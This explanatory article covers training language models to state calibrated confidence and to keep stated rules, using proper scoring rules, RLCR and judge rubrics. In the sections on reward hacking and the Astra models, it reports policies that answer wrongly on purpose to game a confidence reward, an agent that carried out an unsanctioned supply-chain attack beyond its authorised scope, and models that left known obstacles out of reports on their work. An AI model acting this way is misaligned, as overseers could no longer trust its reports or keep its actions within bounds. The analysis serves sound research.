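# Training language models to estimate their own errors and to keep stated rules

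## Background: rewards, judges and calibration

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers train such models in stages, and most of the training steers them towards text that people or programs rate as correct or good. Some researchers also want a model to estimate its own errors and to follow rules written beforehand. To estimate error, the model gives a probability that each answer is right, and over many answers those probabilities should match how often it is right. The rules might limit length, ban a kind of advice, or list the computers that a software agent may access. Work on both aims mostly keeps the usual training methods and changes the loss or the reward.

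### From predicting text to earning a reward

Training starts with prediction. The developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that really comes next gets a high probability. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

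where the sum runs over the T tokens of the text. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms), and one to which it gave 0.01 contributes 4.61. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If sentences about Australia's capital continue with "Canberra" in 80% of cases and with "Sydney" in the other 20%, the best prediction is 0.8 and 0.2. A token's probability therefore estimates what people write, and people sometimes write things that are false.

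With only two outcomes, right and wrong, the same formula becomes binary cross-entropy, and it can train a model to spot errors. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier this way to compare with their own method. The classifier read a problem and another model's worked solution, then estimated the probability q that the solution was right. Its loss was −log q if the solution was right and −log(1 − q) if it was wrong.

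Fine-tuning on examples uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but on different text. The developer collects prompts with responses worth imitating and trains the model to predict those responses. To get a model to write about its own uncertainty, Damani and colleagues generated solutions to 500 problems, had a second model (DeepSeek-R1) write an analysis of the uncertainty in each, and briefly fine-tuned on the results before the main training. A weakness of this method is that the loss compares texts token by token, so a correct answer worded differently from the example gets a high loss, while an answer with one wrong digit may get a very low one.

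In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes a response y to a prompt x. A procedure assigns the response a numerical reward, and training changes the model's parameters to increase the average reward over prompts and responses. For questions with a known answer, the usual choice is the correctness-only reward, which is 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this set-up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Since "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and scores higher when it is correct.

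A reward does not yet tell the training algorithm how to change the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, does this by comparison. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and four responses end in 408, 398, 418 and 398. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The right response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update then makes every token of the first response more probable, including the reasoning that came before the answer, and every token of the others less so. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy, and often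 adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Damani and colleagues left that penalty out.)

If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. Because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, only their relative differences matter. Graded rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A small difference in score, which may only be noise in the scoring, can therefore change the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong.

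### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration can't be checked on a single answer, because that answer is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that the outcome is already fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computing time.

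For example, a model might give ten answers, five right and five wrong. It gives 90% confidence to four of them, of which three are right; 60% to another four, of which two are right; and 20% to the last two, both wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. Here only three contain answers, with gaps of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14.

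The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The three right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, and the wrong one at 90% adds 0.81. The four answers at 60% add 1.04 in total, and the two at 20% add 0.08. The sum is 1.96, which divided by the ten answers gives a score of 0.196.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in 7, the AUROC is (16 + 3.5)/25 = 0.78. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average.

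The table keeps the same ten answers, and so the same 50% accuracy, and changes only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% and 20%, as above | 0.14 | 0.196 | 0.78 |
| 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 75%, 50% and 0% for the same three groups | 0 | 0.175 | 0.78 |
| 40% on each right answer, 30% on each wrong one | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1.00 |

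A model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of the ten answers to double-check. The confidences in the last row are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 35% would separate every right answer from every wrong one. The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor scores best on average by giving the true probability, so it is used in rewards as well as in evaluations.

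The same split shows up in real models. Damani and colleagues used the correctness-only reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make some uncertainty unavoidable. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they prompted the trained model for a confidence as well, its ECE was 0.37, its Brier score 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same scores by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

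They also measured the trained model's confidence in two other ways. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, so it carried information about which answers were right. But its ECE was 0.36, because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, and the tokens are close to certain by the time it writes the answer out. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's last internal layer, had a better ECE of 0.10 but a worse AUROC of 0.55. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from putting 63% on every answer, so the probe had learned little beyond the model's average accuracy. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on whether a report uses ECE or AUROC.

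### Rules, program checks and judge models

A rule is a written requirement on outputs or actions. A short program can check some rules. For "answer in no more than 100 words", code counts the words and returns met or not met. Someone has to decide details such as whether "follow-up" is one word, but after that the check takes little compute and gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same text. The correctness-only reward usually uses a program check too. Damani and colleagues used exact string matching for HotpotQA and a package that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions for their maths problems.

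Other rules can't be checked by a simple program. An example is whether a reply to a worried parent "explains when to seek urgent care", and two careful people may disagree about a vague answer. Developers use a judge model to check such rules. This is a language model that receives the prompt, the response and the rule and returns a verdict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies training on medical and scientific questions where the judge works through a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. Positive weights mark things the response should contain, and negative weights mark things it should avoid. The reward adds up the weights of the good things present and the bad things absent, and divides by the total weight.

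For example, a rubric might give weight 5 to naming the safe dose, 3 to explaining when to seek urgent care, and −2 to recommending an antibiotic for a viral infection. A response that names the dose, omits the urgent care advice and doesn't recommend an antibiotic earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Judges vary considerably in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the majority verdict of three stronger models on responses to science questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria. The small, cheap GPT-4o-mini agreed on 75.8%, and most of its errors were passing criteria that the majority had failed. The paper notes that the three stronger models are only a better reference and can also be wrong.

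### The property, the measurement and the reward

Discussions of this kind of training often confuse the property someone wants with the measurement of it and the reward computed from that measurement. Suppose a company wants replies that a customer can read and understand within a minute. It measures this property by checking whether a reply has at most 150 words, and the model receives a reward of 1 for each reply that passes. A 140-word reply full of dense jargon would pass and earn the full reward, even though a customer could not understand it within a minute.

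Training can reinforce an error even when the judge correctly identifies it. In the rubric above, the judge correctly found that the response left out the advice on urgent care, and the response scored 0.7. If the other responses in its GRPO group scored 0.5, it still has a positive advantage, so training reinforces the whole response, including the omission.

A model's confidence should match how often it is right, across whatever people will ask it. Researchers measure this with expected calibration error (ECE) or a Brier score on a test set. ECE can only score a set of answers, so a reward for a single response has to use something else, such as the squared difference between the model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

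Mahmoud and colleagues point out that training teaches the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, and that the aim behind the rubric affects training only through that judge. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges a similar limit in evaluation. Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so the company relies on proxies, and it considers how well they carry over to unfamiliar settings an open research question.

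Proxies for the same property can diverge widely, as two tests from 2026 show. Both measured whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, keeps to the targets its user has authorised. OpenAI's test gives a model a hard or impossible task that may lead it to go beyond those targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same two models in simulated cybersecurity scenarios, also without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and got the opposite order. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of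 runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra took an action after noting in its reasoning that the action was out of scope.

The results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the tasks differ and the institute warned that the model may have recognised some scenarios as simulations. But neither percentage can be treated as "the rate at which Astra exceeds its scope", and a developer who trained against one test would have little reason to expect better results on the other.

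### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had dropped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also had a fault in how it told users what work it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The first fault is a failure to keep a stated rule. The second leaves the user in the same position as miscalibration does, although it is not strictly miscalibration because it involves no probability. Someone who hands over hours of work cannot recheck all of it and depends on the model's own account of where it may have gone wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra stopped short of finishing its tasks less often than earlier models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls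 the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. That improvement may have made it worse at staying within scope, and Jain described the balance between pushing through obstacles and staying in scope as hard to find.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for the release, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the new model reports its work any better than the one OpenAI withheld.

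## Rewarding a stated probability of being right

The correctness-only reward does not depend on confidence, so a model can earn the maximum while claiming certainty about every guess. A developer can instead ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct, and base the reward on both that probability and whether the answer is correct. A proper scoring rule ensures that the model earns the most, on average, by stating its honest probability. Glenn Brier published the best-known one in 1950 to grade weather forecasts.

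### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The outcome c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule S(q, c) turns the confidence and the outcome into a penalty, and on average the penalty for stating q is

expected penalty = p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every p, setting q = p minimizes the expected penalty. It is strictly proper if no other q achieves that minimum.

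For the Brier score, S(q, c) = (q − c)². The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which multiplies out to q² − 2pq + p, or

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't contain q, so the model's choice of confidence can't change it. The first term is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is the binary cross-entropy from the previous section, which is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence receives a penalty of almost 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the log score, and the log penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%.

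Some sensible-looking penalties are not proper, such as the absolute error |q − c|. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so the best choice is always 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. At p = 0.6, stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.40, while stating the honest 60% gives 0.48. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, built a training loss on the absolute error and added it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable. They argue that the average absolute error can never be smaller than the ECE, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the ECE. That is true, but the bound is not lowest at the calibrated confidence. They replace the 0-or-1 outcome with a smooth estimate of correctness, but the loss is still a straight line in the confidence when that estimate is held fixed.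 They still report an ECE 2.22% to 7.61% lower than with plain DPO on familiar tasks. An improper loss can improve a badly calibrated model, but minimizing it can also push the confidence past the calibrated value.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues combined the Brier score with the correctness-only reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Damani and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The model reasons about the question, writes an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

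R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Full confidence therefore earns 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. To get the expected reward, take the chance of being right, p, and subtract the expected Brier penalty from above:

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6, 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 for stating 1.0, and 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27 for stating 0.3.

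For any given answer, the model earns the most by stating its honest confidence, q = p, because subtracting (q − p)² can only lower the total. At that confidence the reward is p², which increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn only 0.09, even with an honest confidence. The incentive to give the most likely answer depends on how large the reward for being right is relative to the penalty, and under some other proper scoring rules the model can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence.

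The derivation assumes that c is a reliable label. In practice c comes from a checker, so the model learns the probability that the checker will accept its answer. The exact string matching used for HotpotQA marks a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently, and a calibrated confidence would account for that risk. For maths, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors in checking other kinds could make training unstable.

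The derivation also assumes one answer per question. Here p is the success rate among answers that the model cannot tell apart. If the model can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones at all, it does best by stating its average accuracy every time.

The proof shows where the reward is highest, but training may not reach that point. Each response gives only one outcome, so the optimiser has to find the pattern across many responses. Damani and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation because they thought this might help with extremely miscalibrated examples. In forecasting, where the probability is itself the answer, the Brier score also has its optimum at the true probability. Yet *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on such rewards degrades calibration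 in practice.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In the main RLCR experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Training went through the data once, and the model wrote 32 responses to each question. The researchers compared RLCR with the correctness-only reward and with the separate classifier from the previous section, a second seven-billion-parameter model. They then tested each method on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, school and competition maths, common sense and graduate-level science.

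| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

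On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The drop in ECE overstates the gain, because a model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% would have a Brier score of 0.24, and RLCR's was 0.21. Most of the improvement comes from stating the right average confidence, and a smaller part from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The separate classifier did almost as well, with a Brier score of 0.22, but it requires running two large models.

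Most of the effect comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis did little, and its ECE was still 0.34.

The gain also varies between models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23.

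On 15,000 maths problems, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same ECE but was better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. Brief fine-tuning on example analyses before RLCR closed this gap, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% with RLCR alone. Damani and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

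On the unfamiliar tasks, correctness-only training worsened calibration, raising ECE from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR had the lowest ECE, 0.21, just ahead of the classifier's 0.24, but that is still an average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The AUROC hardly changed between HotpotQA (0.69) and the unfamiliar tasks (0.68), so the ability to rank answers transferred, but calibration mostly did not. Someone who uses such a model in a new field can reasonably check its least confident answers first, but shouldn't assume that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

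The model tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the sum should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was giving high confidence to contradictory answers.

Averaging over several datasets can also make a method look better calibrated than it is. The correctness-only model outputs a confidence between 85% and 100% on every question. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because that range happened to match its accuracy there, where every method was right about 90% of the time.

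Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, independently tested RLCR by retraining it as a baseline for their own method. They trained on maths and tested on a range of problems, including hard competition questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.40 to 0.22, but accuracy also fell from 56.9% to 54.8%. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. Maximising the reward doesn't require sacrificing accuracy, so the losses presumably occurred because training didn't reach the maximum. The proof doesn't guarantee that training for calibration will preserve accuracy in practice.

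### Training the confidence apart from the answer

One way to protect accuracy is to train only the confidence, not the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), also an ICLR 2026 paper, takes an answer the model has already generated and rewards the 0-to-10 confidence rating that follows it. The reward is the log score with its sign reversed. Because log 0 is minus infinity, a single wrong answer at full confidence would outweigh everything else in the batch, so the method clips the reward to keep it finite.

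Damani and colleagues tested a similar design with the Brier score in place of the log score. They started from the model already trained on correctness and applied the reward only to the tokens of its analysis and confidence, not to those of its answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE fell to 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than stating 62% every time. They suggest that the starting model's responses may have had too little variety left for further training to work with, or that learning to answer and learning to estimate may help each other.

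A developer can also train the confidence without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then write "Confidence:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100. Just before it writes that number, the model has a probability for each of the 101 possible numbers. Call the probability of number i w(i), scaled so that all 101 add up to 1. The loss, which they call the tokenised Brier score, is

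loss = Σ w(i) × (c − i/100)²

This loss is the Brier penalty the model would incur on average if it drew the number at random from its own probabilities. By the earlier algebra, each number i has an expected penalty of (i/100 − p)² plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to 100p, which is 67 for an answer that is right two times in three. Training needs only a label marking each answer right or wrong, whereas earlier methods required inventing a target confidence for each example, for instance by sampling many answers and counting how often they agreed.

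Li and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on HotpotQA. On that dataset, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. On four datasets outside the training data, Llama's average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13. The loss and the dataset were the same for all three models, and the proof covers them equally, so the large differences in improvement must come from the models and how they respond to fine-tuning.

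### More than one confidence

RL-ARC asks the model for a confidence *a* that its answer is right and a confidence *r* that the reasoning behind it is sound. Lee and Lee keep the RLCR reward for *a* and subtract an extra penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is proportional to (*a* − *r*)², so the model loses reward if it is sure of the answer but unsure of the reasoning. For a wrong answer, the penalty is proportional to *r*².

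With these extra terms, the combined reward is not proper for the answer confidence. They lower the best r whenever the answer might be wrong, which in turn lowers the best a, so the best answer confidence is below p for any uncertain answer. If both penalties had a weight of 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn the most at a = 0.48 and r = 0.29.

It nevertheless gave better calibration than RLCR in Lee and Lee's tests. On unfamiliar tasks, the ECE was 0.16 against RLCR's 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.19 against 0.28 for the Llama model. The two methods had the same AUROC, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.64 for Llama. These results are consistent with the penalty mostly lowering the confidence of overconfident models. On a task where a model was already cautious, the same penalty could make its calibration worse. The accuracy results favour the method more clearly, as the Llama model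 reached 56.7% on maths, compared with 52.1% under RLCR.

A single stated confidence is less useful for a long answer. If a response has ten sentences and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Stating 60% for the whole response would be accurate, but the reader wouldn't know which sentence to doubt. The model can instead state a confidence for each sentence, and the Brier term can be averaged over the sentences. *LoVeC*, which *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites, applies reinforcement learning to stated confidence in long-form text.

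The labels are harder to carry over than the formula, because someone or something has to decide whether each sentence is true, including sentences that are vague or partly right. The incentive to give the most likely answer also changes when the model chooses what to write about. An RLCR-style reward for each sentence would be highest for sentences that are almost certain to be true, so a biography that says only that its subject "was born and later worked" would score very well. A usable reward would also have to depend on how informative the sentences are.

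When a question has several plausible answers, the model can give a confidence for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write a set of different answers in one response. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers in the set minus the average Brier penalty across the set. When only one answer can be right, a separate formatting reward requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%.

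On DDXPlus, a dataset of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, Puri and colleagues compared one response containing three diagnoses with three separate responses from an ordinary RLCR model. The single response had better coverage of the correct diagnoses (0.77 against 0.65) and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. The correctness part of the reward is the same wherever a correct diagnosis appears in the list, which may explain part of the drop. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities to rule out would probably prefer the single response, but someone who will act on the first suggestion would not. On a programming dataset, the single response's first answer was correct more often than the ordinary model's (48% against 27%).

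### When a direct loss is better than reinforcement learning

ConfTuner and RLCR both use the Brier score, but they apply it to different parts of the response. ConfTuner treats the answer as given and trains only the stated confidence. It computes how the loss changes with the probability of each confidence number and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. RLCR rewards the whole response, including the reasoning. It needs reinforcement learning because reasoning consists of discrete words sampled at random, and a loss on the final number can't be differentiated back through that sampling.

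If the model only picks from a fixed list of options, the two approaches can be nearly equivalent. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof, credited to the developer Anthony Maio. The model assigns a probability π(a) to each option a, and c(a) is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Training draws one option according to these probabilities and gives a reward of c(a) − π(a). Suppose a court document could go to three offices, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is right. The reward is then 0.7 for drawing the second office, −0.5 for the first and −0.2 for the third.

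A basic policy-gradient method multiplies this payment, treated as a fixed number, by the gradient of log π(a). Averaged over the draws, the update is

Σ π(a) × (c(a) − π(a)) × ∇log π(a) = Σ (c(a) − π(a)) × ∇π(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (π(a) − c(a))²

The first step uses π∇log π = ∇π. The last expression is half the negative gradient of the Brier score, so on average the sampled rewards update the model as minimizing the score directly would, but with half the step size.

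If documents that look alike belong to the first office 60% of the time and the second 40%, the correctness-only reward pushes the model towards always choosing the first office. With the reward c(a) − π(a), the model's probabilities for the two offices settle at 0.6 and 0.4.

Antunes and colleagues conclude that a developer who knows the right option should use the direct loss, because it has the same optimum without the noise from drawing options at random. Reinforcement learning is appropriate when the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right. For example, when an office returns a misdirected document, the developer learns that the choice was wrong but not where the document should have gone.

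They trained their own small model on legal documents with a direct loss that added the Brier score to the log score. On 9,092 test documents, the model agreed with an existing classifier 91.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.011. That classifier, also a language model, supplied the labels, so the ECE measures how well the new model predicts the classifier's verdicts, not how often either model is right.

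Their results also show that calibration depends closely on the data used to fit it. After training the model, they rescaled its probabilities to fit synthetic examples. This reduced the ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 on a separate set of synthetic multiple-choice questions. But on a public dataset of short user requests, it raised the average log score from 0.123 to 0.232, where lower is better.

TypeSafe offers Jev, a commercial hosted model that answers multiple-choice, rating-scale and yes-or-no questions with probabilities and writes no text. According to Antunes and colleagues, TypeSafe calls its training objective "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has published neither the method nor the model's architecture. The reward c(a) − π(a) comes from Maio's open reimplementation, so Jev's actual reward may differ. In an independent comparison cited by Antunes and colleagues, Rafe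 and Das swapped the words "yes" and "no" between the descriptions of the two possible answers. The swap changed about half of Jev's answers, compared with at most 6.5% for decision models fine-tuned on the task.

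## When a confidence reward makes wrong answers pay

A model that answers every question with "Unknown" and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is never right and never claims to be. Its ECE and Brier score are both 0, and a proper scoring rule on its own gives it the best possible score. RLCR avoids this problem because an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns an average reward of p², so answers more likely to be right earn more. Small changes to the reward can remove that protection. The policy then learns to give wrong answers with low confidence because doing so increases its reward, which Tan, Lin and colleagues call confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

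### Doubling the penalty

Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier penalty in RLCR:

R = c − 2(q − c)²

The best confidence is still the honest one, q = p, and the average reward there is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The expected reward for an attempt with honest confidence is negative whenever p, the chance of a right answer, is below one half. If p is 40% and the model states 40% confidence, a right answer earns 0.28 and a wrong one earns −0.32, for an average of −0.08. Writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so GRPO reinforces the "Unknown" responses over the honest attempts. Once every response in the group is "Unknown" at 0%, the rewards are all equal and GRPO provides no signal that would bring the attempts back.

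If the Brier penalty has weight k, with k above 1, the break-even point is 1 − 1/k, which is 9% for k = 1.1, 50% for k = 2 and 67% for k = 3. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score gives an average reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is negative below p ≈ 0.65, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets a lower average reward than a deliberate error.

The policy can also give up only part of the time. Tan and colleagues describe one that answers properly on some attempts, writes gibberish on the rest and lowers its stated confidence to match. With the doubled penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.12. If the policy writes gibberish half the time and always states 10%, the average rises to −0.08. When stated confidence matches the chance p of being right, the average reward is p(2p − 1), which is lowest at p = 0.25. Below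 that point, any drop in accuracy raises the reward. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a slight drop lowers it, but giving up completely still raises it.

### The conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues write the reward as two functions of the stated confidence, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. The average reward is then

E(q, p) = p × f(q) + (1 − p) × g(q)

They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

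- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls, so confidence makes a right answer earn more and a wrong one earn less.
- Proper scoring: for every p, E(q, p) is highest at q = p and nowhere else.
- Best effort: the honest reward E(p, p) rises with p.

The weak version of the definition allows ties. The correctness-only reward is weakly non-hackable, because it gives no reason to answer wrongly but also no reason to state one confidence over another. Tan and colleagues prove that proper scoring implies the interpretability condition, so that condition is redundant.

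Their theorem turns the definition into a test on the two functions. A reward is weakly non-hackable if and only if

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q = h(q), with h(q) ≤ 0 for every q, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g, and f(0) and g(0) are their limits as confidence approaches zero. If h is negative everywhere, the reward is strictly non-hackable.

The equation sets the ratio between gains and losses. At 80% confidence, a slight increase in stated confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer four times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones at p = 0.8, so the two effects cancel and training does not push the stated confidence away from 80%.

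The last inequality removes any incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The derivative of the honest reward E(p, p) is f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p), and the last two terms cancel because of the exchange rate, leaving f(p) − g(p). This gap never shrinks as confidence rises, because f does not fall and g does not rise. So if the gap is nonnegative at zero confidence, it is nonnegative at every confidence level, and the honest reward never falls as an answer becomes more likely to be correct.

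| Reward | f(q), right answer | g(q), wrong answer | f(0) − g(0) | Non-hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | Weakly |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0 | Yes |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | −1 | No |
| Brier score alone | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −1 | No |
| Correctness plus log score | 1 + log q | log(1 − q) | −∞ | No |
| Brier-log hybrid | q | q + log(1 − q) | 0 | Yes |

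RLCR only just passes, because its penalty has the largest weight that a correctness reward of 1 allows. A developer can lower that weight but can't raise it without failing. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number makes no difference, because only the ratio between the correctness reward and the penalty matters.

### Why a bounded score can still be unsafe

Damani and colleagues had already pointed out that the log score breaks RLCR's guarantee, and that a bounded proper score can replace the Brier score. A bounded score has a largest possible penalty, so a large enough correctness reward can always outweigh it, but the developer still has to set the reward that high. For example, a correctness reward of 1 is too small for the doubled Brier penalty, even though that penalty never exceeds 2.

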